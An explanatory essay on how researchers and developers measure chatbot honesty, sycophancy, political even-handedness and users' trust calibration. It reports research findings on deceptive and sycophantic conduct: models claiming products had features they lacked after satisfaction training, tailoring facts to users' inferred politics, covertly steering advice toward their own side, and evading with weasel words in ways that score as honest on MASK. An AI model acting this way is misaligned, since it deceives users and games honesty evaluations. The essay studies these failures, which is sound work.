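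The benchmark's automatic labels are fairly reliable. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 cases by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private cases, is now about 96%. Other recent models score lower. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of around 45% for CWM, a coding model, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Researchers can also raise a model's score without teaching it new facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity as it generated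 text raised its honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

A score of 96% means that the model lied in 4% of cases, not that it answered honestly in the other 96%. Evasive answers and unstable positions count as not lying, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Scale Labs puts such responses at roughly 25% to 35% of the total, depending on the model. If a model with a score of 96% gave them 30% of the time, it gave a plainly honest answer in only 66% of cases.

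The cases were tested on models from 2024 to find prompts that made those models lie. Newer models may lie less often in response to these prompts for that reason alone.

Companies have used the MASK benchmark in deciding whether to release models. In 2025 xAI set a 50% limit on a model's dishonesty rate, then released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, according to the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The company argued that few people would use that model as a general assistant. It still reports a MASK result in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which it revised five days after publication, partly to correct that result.

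Some gaps matter especially for disputes with users. *The MASK Benchmark* counts lies of omission as evasion, as its developers acknowledged in an online discussion. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a newer collection of tests, Liar's Bench, includes strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. It is also unclear whether a model asserts a falsehood when it continues someone else's text. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a model that continued a user's draft crediting George Washington Carver with inventing peanut butter. The benchmark's judge did not treat the continuation as a commitment to the claim, but a newer lie detector counted it as an assertion.

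A high MASK score is also weak evidence of how well a model could deceive if it tried. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as the impostor in a social deduction game and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

To test for sycophantic lies, a researcher could replace the press statement with a user who insists, without offering evidence, that violent crime rose in 2025. Ren and colleagues avoided phrases like "new evidence suggests" because a model could reasonably change its position in response, and its answer would then be honest.

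### A lie, a role or a changed position

A model can give two conflicting answers without lying, even when it has no new evidence. Smith and colleagues examined a MASK case in which the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Its instructions describe a security breach that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it wrote the scene like a story, with the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. MASK would count this reply as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the situation to be real, and if it didn't, it was writing fiction rather than lying.

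Smith and colleagues found some support for this by asking Google's models whether they would expect to see such instructions in actual use. The larger, newer models judged most of the MASK instructions much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers don't show that the model was already treating the scene as fiction while it wrote.

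In another example, a user told Google's Gemma model that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often chose a wrong answer, then explained that it had done so on purpose. A program that only compared Gemma's letter with the correct one would record a lie, even though the model hid nothing from the user.

A researcher who looks only for known falsehoods, and ignores whether the model meant to deceive, still has to decide whether fiction counts as false and whether the model's position changed during the conversation. Asking the model may not settle these questions, because a model that is keeping up a lie may repeat it when asked.

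Changing the audience partway through a conversation can help show whether a model is only telling a user what they want to hear. Suppose a chatbot starts out saying that violent crime fell in 2025, and after a long argument agrees with the user that it rose. A researcher could copy the conversation up to that point and ask the model to write a short factual note for a different reader. If the model writes that crime fell, it was probably telling the user what they wanted to hear. If it writes that crime rose, its position has probably changed. To check for role-play, the researcher could ask the model to drop any role it is playing and answer again. These tests would not detect a model that told the same lie to everyone.

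### Changing only the user

Researchers can also look for sycophancy by keeping the question the same and varying who seems to be asking. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) to questions from two political quizzes and Pew Research Center surveys.

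All six models leaned left on both quizzes and on the surveys when they had no information about who was asking. Törnberg and Schimmel compared each model's survey answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The table covers the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most.

| Words before the question | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
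| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. An introduction from a university researcher studying AI changed little. Törnberg and Schimmel think that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner, so telling them that the user is a Democrat adds little. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% when the person was introduced as a Democrat, and 19% when introduced as a Republican.

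The measured left lean is still real. Introducing the user as a student made no difference, and introducing them as an "ordinary American" or a "retiree" moved the answers slightly to the right, by less than a tenth as much as "conservative Republican" did. But a single test that doesn't introduce the user is a poor guide to the answers a conservative user will get.

The shift may not all be sycophancy. A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view, in which case it is following an instruction. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but reply that the models furthest to the left moved the most, whereas a model with firm political commitments should resist such an instruction. That reply is weak, because models that all tried to imitate a conservative would end up in similar places,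 and those that started furthest left would move the most. The models also moved further right than left partly because they had more room to do so, since a model that already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can move left by only 25 percentage points.

Whether a model should adapt its answer to the user depends on the question. Someone who asks which tax plan to support may want advice based on their own values, so a good adviser would give a conservative and a socialist different answers. But a user's party has no bearing on whether violent crime fell in 2025. A model that tells Democrats it fell and Republicans it rose is being dishonest with one group, unless it has no stable position. Some personal details do matter to factual questions, as when a user mentions living in Canada and the model reports Canadian figures.

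Most of Törnberg and Schimmel's questions were about opinions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) includes factual questions. The researchers added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. Some of the questions asked for a yes-or-no answer about a politically charged fact, on subjects such as climate change. The two models they tested, Llama3 and Qwen3, were more likely to give answers that fit a conservative worldview when the earlier conversation came from an older person, and a liberal worldview when it came from a younger person.

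Nobody had told the models anyone's age, so users may get different facts without mentioning who they are. But Kearney and colleagues used whole conversations, which differ in subject as well as style, and the models may have been reacting to opinions people expressed in them. The researchers also measured the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer a user sees.

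A cleaner test would be to ask the model "Did violent crime rise or fall in the United States in 2025?" many times, varying only a sentence about the user's politics. The researcher would record whether the model reported a rise or a fall, what figure it gave, and which data series the figure came from. The model's tone could reasonably vary, but it should give the same answer on whether crime rose or fell.

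### Even-handedness, as companies measure it

AI companies' own tests of political bias have to allow for factual disagreement. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic covered from five political perspectives. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing to answer without good reason. Dismissing the user's viewpoint counts as a fault only when the language goes "beyond factual disagreement", so a chatbot would not lose points for politely telling a user who believes crime rose that it fell.

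On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is very biased, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, especially those written from a liberal perspective.

OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often answers to those questions are biased. If one response in 1,000 answered such a question, up to 10% of those answers could be biased without the overall figure exceeding 0.01%.

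A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presented a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an argument for a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for a Republican one. A model does well if it helps both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

OpenAI used its own GPT-5 as the grader, and Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may not detect a slant that it shares. However, Claude rated two competitors slightly above itself, and when GPT-5 regraded a sample, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes the graders' largest disagreement, which was over Llama 4, to GPT-5 sometimes passing pairs in which one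 reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

Agreement between the two graders would be more reassuring if they had been trained on different text, since models trained on much the same text may share an idea of what neutral writing looks like. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoid this problem by surveying the public, and Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could adjust their models based on what users perceive. But the public's ratings again depend on users' own beliefs.

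The test conditions also favored Claude somewhat. Anthropic ran its own models with their standard instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any instructions. The company acknowledges that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, outside researchers Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's pairs to test newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. The grader and settings may have differed from Anthropic's, so Grok's fall from 96% doesn't necessarily mean that xAI's models became less even-handed.

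### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues also built their own test, because a model can help both sides and still treat them differently. They asked models to argue for and against 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave two answers that would not look biased separately. It wrote a long critique of Christianity under ten headings, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a shorter, more careful critique of particular practices.

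One score measures whether the tone and framing match within each pair, and the other measures how helpful the answers are. A model could do well on the first by hedging every answer, and on the second by writing propaganda for whoever asks. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for matching tone and framing and 76.3% for helpfulness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and 72.8%.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. For some prompts, they rewarded the model for being helpful. For others, the reward was highest when an answer was both helpful and midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The model's tone score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. They used Gemini to grade answers during training and GPT-5.5 afterward, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to produce answers that one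 grader scores highly.

The name of the second score, "Helpfulness Consistency", is misleading because the score averages separately graded answers. A model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone. The method also depends on the two examples being equally far from neutral.

The midpoint is a sensible target for an essay on gun control, but not for a question with a known answer. The midpoint between "crime rose" and "crime fell" is "crime stayed the same", which is false if either claim is true. Phan and colleagues intend the training only for contested questions. They also suggest adapting it to sycophancy by using a flattering answer and a contrarian one as the two examples. On a factual question, that could reward a model for partly agreeing with a mistaken user unless the developer also scored accuracy.

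### Advice that favors the model's own side

A model can pass a test of even-handedness and still push users toward its own opinion. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on subjects from public policy to software design. They first made each model choose a side six times per question to establish its own position. Then, in new conversations, they either asked the model to argue for a given side or presented a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through.

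Two judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the model had chosen. Each question produced two scores, one for each way the user could lean. Their average measures how much the model's own position influenced the reply, and half their difference measures how much the user's position did. For example, if a model scored +3 when the user agreed with it and +1 when the user disagreed, the influence of the model's position would be 2 and that of the user's would be 1.

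When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, whichever side they had chosen. The user's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the model's own was close to zero. Many of the requests in Anthropic's test are similar to this one, which helps explain how a model can do well there and still give one-sided advice.

When users wanted help thinking about public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8 and Ministral mostly followed the user's opinion, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but for different reasons. When they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%.

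Across all subjects, replies one-sidedly criticized the user's position 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Sonnet disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok in 1%. Qwen would write an excellent argument for the technology GraphQL if a software developer who leaned toward it asked for one, but would argue for its rival, REST, if the same developer asked for help deciding.

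Researchers may be able to detect a model's position even when its advice doesn't reveal it. Ministral followed users' political opinions almost perfectly, yet Pradhan and colleagues could still identify the model's own side from its internal activity. Their simple classifier did so with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. Changing this kind of activity reversed the advice in two of the three models whose internals they could access.

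None of this is lying in the sense used here, because the questions have no true answer for a model to misstate. But a user who accuses such a chatbot of quietly taking sides could be right, even if every sentence in its reply is true. A position a model takes only when forced to choose may also be too weak to call an opinion, which is why the difference between Muse and Sonnet matters.

### Too vague to contradict anyone

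A chatbot can also avoid accusations of dishonesty by saying nothing definite. If a user insists that violent crime rose, the chatbot can reply that "crime trends are complex, and experts point to many factors," which contradicts nobody. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, call such phrases weasel words, and distinguish them from paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead. Among the models they tested, which are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used weasel words in 36% of its answers to questions about political opinions, and GPT-4o-mini used them in 83%.

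Liang and colleagues measured how closely a model's claims follow what it represents as true. They correlated the probability that a model assigns to a statement with whether it asserts the statement, then subtracted the absolute value of the correlation from 1. A result near 1 means that the model's claims are almost unrelated to what it represents as true. A perfectly honest model would score near 0, but so would one that always asserted the opposite of what it represents as true, so the sign of the correlation matters too.

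Training on user satisfaction raised this measure by 0.285 for models acting as shopping assistants. When the models had information that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, they claimed it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterward. They still represented the facts almost as well as before but were less likely to report them.

The results for weasel words are less certain because human raters hardly agreed on what counted as one (their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Vague wording can also be honest. "Experts disagree" is a good answer when experts do disagree, and a model without access to the 2025 figures should express uncertainty.

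Asking a model the same question as users with different beliefs can help distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion, because honest uncertainty should be about the same whoever asks. If a chatbot tells a neutral questioner that crime fell by 9.3%, but tells someone who believes it rose that the picture is complicated, it is avoiding contradicting that person. The second answer would not count as a lie on the MASK benchmark, so training a model only to score well on it might produce more answers like that.

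### Sorting an accusation of lying

A developer who receives an accusation of lying can combine these tests into four checks:

1. **The claim.** Was the statement true, according to the best evidence available when the model made it?
2. **The model's position.** Does the same version of the model, with the same access to web search, give the same answer to neutral questions in new conversations? If not, could a role or something earlier in the conversation explain the change?
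3. **Omissions.** Did the answer leave out something that would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion? Do the model's omissions favor the same party across many questions?
4. **The user's prior.** How likely did the user think the claim was before reading the answer?

The user's prior belief comes last because it should not affect the verdict on the model's honesty. A user with an extreme belief may still have caught the model lying. The first three checks lead to the following classifications.

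| Statement | Neutral answers | Omissions | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The same | None that matter | Disagreement |
| True | The same | Repeatedly favor one party | Slant |
| False | The same | Any | Error, possibly with slant |
| True or false | The opposite | Any | Lie, unless a role or a changed position explains it |
| True or false | Inconsistent | Any | No stable position, so honesty is undetermined |

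Nobody could do this for every complaint, but a random sample would show roughly what share of accusations belongs in each row. The developer should also check a sample of answers that drew no complaints, since users seldom object to a sycophantic lie.

One user called a chatbot a liar for saying that violent crime fell in 2025. The FBI's estimate supports the chatbot's claim, and so does the victim survey, though less clearly when simple assault is included.

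Suppose the developer then asks the model "Did violent crime rise in 2025?" in five new conversations and "Did violent crime fall in 2025?" in five others. In all ten, the model answers that it fell. The model was therefore honest, as far as this kind of test can establish.

The answer did leave out the victim survey, which would have added a caveat without reversing the conclusion. The omission could still be part of a pattern, so the developer asks about 2020 to 2024, when the police figures fell slightly and the survey's rate rose. If the chatbot quoted only the police figures for both periods, it would be incomplete but consistent. If it quoted the police figures for 2025 and only the survey for the earlier period, both choices would suit Republicans, and the developer should test more questions for slant. Suppose it gives both series for the earlier period and further questions show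 no slant.

The accusation then counts as disagreement. The user asked why crime rose, which shows that they already thought it unlikely that crime had fallen, as the chatbot claimed. Asking them to rate that likelihood from 0 to 100 before the answer would have been more precise. The developer needs that number to compare this complaint with ratings from users who expected the opposite. If the user had already thought that crime fell, disagreement about crime could not explain the accusation, and the developer would have to look for another cause, such as the chatbot's tone or an earlier answer.

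## Calibrating trust among users with opposed beliefs

A chatbot that truthfully says violent crime did not rise will fail to inform a user who believes it did and thinks the chatbot is lying. Trust calibration concerns what users do with a model's answers, which honesty tests don't cover because they measure only the model. Users can err through overreliance (accepting wrong answers) or underreliance (rejecting right ones).

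The simplest measure of trust calibration compares two percentages:

calibration gap = share of answers that users accept − share of answers that are right

A positive gap indicates net overreliance, and a negative gap indicates net underreliance. A gap of zero can still hide many mistakes.

### Why a good average can mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 contested yes-or-no questions. Fifty of its answers agree with a particular user's beliefs and 50 contradict them, and 40 answers in each group are right. The user accepts every answer that agrees with their beliefs and 60% of those that contradict them, whether the answers are right or wrong.

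| Answers | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 congenial | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | +20 points |
| 50 uncongenial | 24 | 16 | 6 | 4 | −20 points |
| All 100 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The user accepts 80 of the 100 answers, which matches the model's accuracy. But 16 of the accepted answers are wrong and 16 of the rejected ones are right, so the user makes 32 mistakes. Accepting every answer would result in only 20. The average looks perfect because the user relies too much on answers that fit their beliefs and too little on those that don't, and the two errors cancel out.

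Sorting the answers by political direction would not reveal the problem if the developer pooled all users. Suppose 50 of the answers suit Republicans and 50 suit Democrats, and equal numbers from each party behave like this user, accepting all the answers that suit their party and 60% of the rest. The acceptance rate is 80% for both sets of answers, so the developer would see a gap of zero in each. The developer has to compare users who held similar priors on the same claim. Party is a poor substitute for those priors, since by November 2026 Republicans and Democrats were only ten points apart on whether crime had risen.

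The developer also has to measure the model's accuracy separately for congenial and uncongenial answers. In the example, the user's own beliefs are right on only 50 of the 100 questions, no better than a coin flip. These are the 40 on which the user agrees with a right answer and the 10 on which the user disagrees with a wrong one. If a user were instead right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's, the model would be right on about 90% of the answers congenial to that user and 63% of the uncongenial ones. That user would be fairly well calibrated if they accepted all of the congenial answers and 60% of the uncongenial ones. A user who doubts uncongenial answers more is therefore not necessarily biased, as the Bayesian account of distrust would also suggest.

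Closing the gap in each half is still not enough. A user who accepted a random 80% of the congenial answers and a random 80% of the uncongenial ones would have a gap of zero in both, yet would again make 32 mistakes. A second measure detects this:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Both of these users score zero. Someone who accepted 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones would score 50 points. That person would also accept 80 answers but make only 16 mistakes.

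### Trust in right and wrong answers

Effects of trust canceled out in a similar way in an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). In it, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first showed that they recognized themselves in a mirror. Next to each question, they saw an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right three times and wrong three times. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

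People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Across all questions, trust made no significant difference to accuracy. If the chatbot had been right more than half the time, more trust would presumably have helped on average, but people would still have accepted more of its wrong answers.

Participants had some sense of which questions might be too hard for a chatbot, but it didn't reliably help them judge the answers. When they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, they rejected its answer more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

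These were trivia questions, so few participants can have cared about the answers. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used political claims instead. They had 1,147 UK residents research issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine, and measured belief in true and false statements before and after. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by about the same amount with either tool. The changes were small, less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

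In a further experiment with 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed. Their beliefs changed in much the same way as those of people who used the ordinary version. This is reassuring but rather surprising, because sycophantic chatbots strongly affected people in other experiments. Perhaps people who are researching a specific claim ask neutral questions, which give a sycophantic chatbot less to agree with. The averages also don't show whether people learned equally from welcome and unwelcome answers, since a person who accepted only the corrections that suited them could still have improved overall.

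### Combining ratings from opposed users

Developers use ratings to choose between possible answers, and a simple average favors whichever side has more raters. X faces the same problem with Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. In a system like this, a note appears prominently if people from across the political spectrum approve of it (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Meta announced in January 2025 that it would adopt community notes too.

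X does this with a technique called matrix factorization. Its program turns each rating into a number from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and predicts it as follows:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept reflects how generous a rater is overall, and the factors reflect viewpoint. The predicted rating goes up if the rater's factor and the note's factor have the same sign, and down if they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint, and X displays a note if its intercept is high enough.

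The program has no data on which raters are on the left or the right. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until its predictions are close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier for intercepts than for factors, so the program attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. In practice the factor tends to correlate with politics, because politics divides the raters most.

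In a simplified example without the penalty, 80 left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. The overall mean is 0.5, and all the raters are equally generous.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters who find it helpful | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | +0.20 | 0 |
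| B | 95% | 10% | 78% | +0.025 | −0.425 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | −0.30 | 0 |

For note B, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.425 = 0.95 for left-leaning raters and 0.5 + 0.025 − 0.425 = 0.10 for right-leaning raters. Note B beats note A on a simple average because most of the raters are on the left, but note A wins easily on intercept. A chatbot developer could score answers the same way, and one-sided answers would no longer benefit from a one-sided pool of raters.

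Ordinary people may accept the verdicts of such a pool. Glauser describes a study by Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues in which both Democratic- and Republican-leaning participants preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. But participants could trust a jury of laypeople at least as much as experts if it was large, had equal numbers from each political group, and discussed the question first.

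### Approval from both sides is not truth

A true note can score badly if one side rejects it. Suppose a note says that crime fell, and people rate it helpful unless they think crime rose. By Gallup's figures, about 10% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats would have rated it helpful in October 2024. With an overall mean of 0.5, its intercept would have been about −0.10. In November 2026, 65% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats would have rated such a note helpful, which gives an intercept of about +0.10. Two notes with equally good evidence would have received quite different scores because public opinion had changed, and a false note that both sides liked would have scored higher than either.

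This complicates comparisons between chatbots and Community Notes. According to Glauser, Grok and Perplexity mostly agreed with the notes about which posts were misleading, but rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that the notes had judged misleading. Some of these ratings are probably chatbot errors, but the percentages can't be used as error rates, because a note is displayed when raters have approved it and may still be wrong.

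A developer could avoid much of this problem by checking replies for accuracy before using ratings to choose among them. Suppose a model drafts five replies to the user who thinks that violent crime rose in 2025. The developer discards any reply that says crime rose, misstates the figures in some other way, or leaves out an important caveat, however popular it is. The developer then ranks the rest by the approval they get from both sides, to find the one that seems clearest and fairest to people who disagree.

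AI may be good at writing text that passes both tests. In *AI Fact-Checks Rated More Helpful, Less Ideological Than Human Ones*, Smith reports an experiment in which raters from across the political spectrum found AI-written notes more helpful and less ideological than notes by people. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so its details about the models and methods deserve some caution. According to the article, raters didn't know which notes came from an AI. If so, the result concerns the wording of the notes, not whether people trust AI as a fact-checker. The method could also favor notes that sound neutral over notes that are correct.

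### Ways to contradict a user

A chatbot contradicting a user can show its sources, admit uncertainty, present several views or adopt a more neutral tone. Each might make the user more willing to accept the answer, which helps only if the answer is right. In the earlier example, the chatbot gives 50 uncongenial answers, 40 right and 10 wrong, and the user accepts 60% of them. If a tactic raised acceptance to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, the user would accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, making six fewer mistakes. If only 20 of the 50 were right, the user would accept four more right answers and six more wrong ones, making two more mistakes. A tactic that raises acceptance equally for right and wrong answers therefore reduces mistakes only when the chatbot is right more than half the time on the claims the user doubts.

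**Showing sources** could help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because a user who follows a link may find that it doesn't support the answer. Few people seem to do this. Every initial answer in Yazan and colleagues' experiment came with working links, yet the chatbot's links accounted for only about 1% of participants' visits to ordinary websites. Visiting such websites didn't predict higher accuracy, whereas consulting another AI tool did. Participants chose what to consult, so this doesn't show that a second chatbot is a better check than a search engine. Links can still help the minority who want to check, and they let outsiders catch errors.

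The arguments in an answer may matter more than the links. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) describes a study in which talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. Firm believers changed their minds less, but still somewhat, so contradiction can evidently work even on strong beliefs. The chatbot was arguing against dubious theories, so the study can't show whether people would have resisted it if it had been wrong.

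**Stating uncertainty** has better support as a way to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, though the evidence doesn't come from political questions. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues note that people with the tool still did worse overall than people without any AI.

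Expressing uncertainty helps only if the model does it more when it is more likely to be wrong. A chatbot that hedged every unwelcome answer to avoid an argument would make users less likely to accept those answers, right or wrong. If acceptance in the example fell from 60% to 40%, the user would reject eight more right answers and only two more wrong ones. The model should therefore hedge based on the evidence, not on how annoyed the user is likely to be.

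**A neutral tone** might also help users notice errors. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave participants either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but not quite statistically significant. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to accept answers in general, without helping them judge which to accept. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so it was not especially cold.

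### A chatbot that shows both sides

Presenting several views is the most obvious way to avoid seeming biased. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested this approach on a group that might be expected to distrust almost any source. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered eight news articles on climate change and summarized the ones people chose. Four articles supported mainstream views, two alleged a secret plot by powerful people, and two argued against climate alarmism.

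The first experiment had 177 US participants. The researchers kept only people who scored very low or very high on a questionnaire about conspiracy theories in general, and excluded many others who had barely used the chatbot. Participants read at least four summaries, then rated Infobot on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Low belief in conspiracies (93 people) | High belief in conspiracies (84 people) |
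|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 4.39 | 5.48 |
| Attitude toward it | 4.55 | 5.98 |
| Intention to use one like it | 4.05 | 5.86 |

Dubey and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Their prediction may have failed because the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought humans had caused global warming, so mainstream articles may not have contradicted the conspiracy believers much. The second experiment therefore selected people by their belief in conspiracy theories about climate change. It had only 58 participants, 23 of them believers, but the believers again trusted the chatbot more, according to *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026).

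These results show that people with unusual beliefs can like a balanced chatbot. They are much weaker evidence that balance caused the trust, because nobody used a one-sided version. Before the first experiment, participants were told that such chatbots present a balanced selection of news, which may have encouraged them to see this one as fair. The believers in that experiment were also younger, and younger people may simply like chatbots more.

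The experiments are even less informative about trust calibration. Dubey and colleagues asked about trust in the chatbot as a whole, not in the accurate articles. If half of a chatbot's articles take a fringe position, someone who trusts it less may be judging it more accurately. Conspiracy believers in the first experiment also spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles and on one of the others. They may have trusted Infobot partly because it offered views they already liked, and may have learned little from the rest.

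### When balance misleads

Dubey raised this problem in an interview with Dolan. Scientists don't seriously dispute that climate change is happening, so giving mainstream and fringe articles equal space risks suggesting that they do. The feature that made people like the chatbot could then make misinformation seem more credible.

A defender of balance could reply that people who distrust mainstream sources won't listen to a chatbot that offers nothing else, but will see mainstream articles if they come for the alternative ones. In the first experiment, conspiracy believers read 184 mainstream summaries and 153 alternative ones, about the same proportion as everyone else. This advantage over a source they would never open supports including a rejected view in an answer, but doesn't support giving it equal weight.

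A chatbot can take a user's view seriously without treating it as equally likely to be true. It could tell the user who thinks violent crime rose in 2025 that it fell. It could then address the best reason for doubt, that police records miss unreported crimes, by adding what the victim survey shows.

Balance is appropriate when the evidence is mixed, as it is for crime from 2020 to 2024, or when people disagree about values, as they do on the death penalty. The choice is harder when people disagree about whether the facts are settled. A chatbot will state errors confidently if it calls questions settled too early, but it will mislead people about climate change if it never calls any question settled.

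### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance relevant to how their models should disagree with users. OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, and announced the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the Model Spec's five central values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which involves helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

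*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies these values to disagreement. According to the passage, a model fails its users if it "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what they really want. It should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. It can raise these points, but the decision remains the user's. For a user who is wrong about a crime statistic, this seems to mean giving the correct figure and the reasons for it, without hiding the disagreement or arguing until the user gives in.

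The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a more specific rule. It said that a model could empathize with the reasons for a user's opinion but should not change its position merely to agree, and that the factual part of its answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the rule probably still reflects what OpenAI wants.

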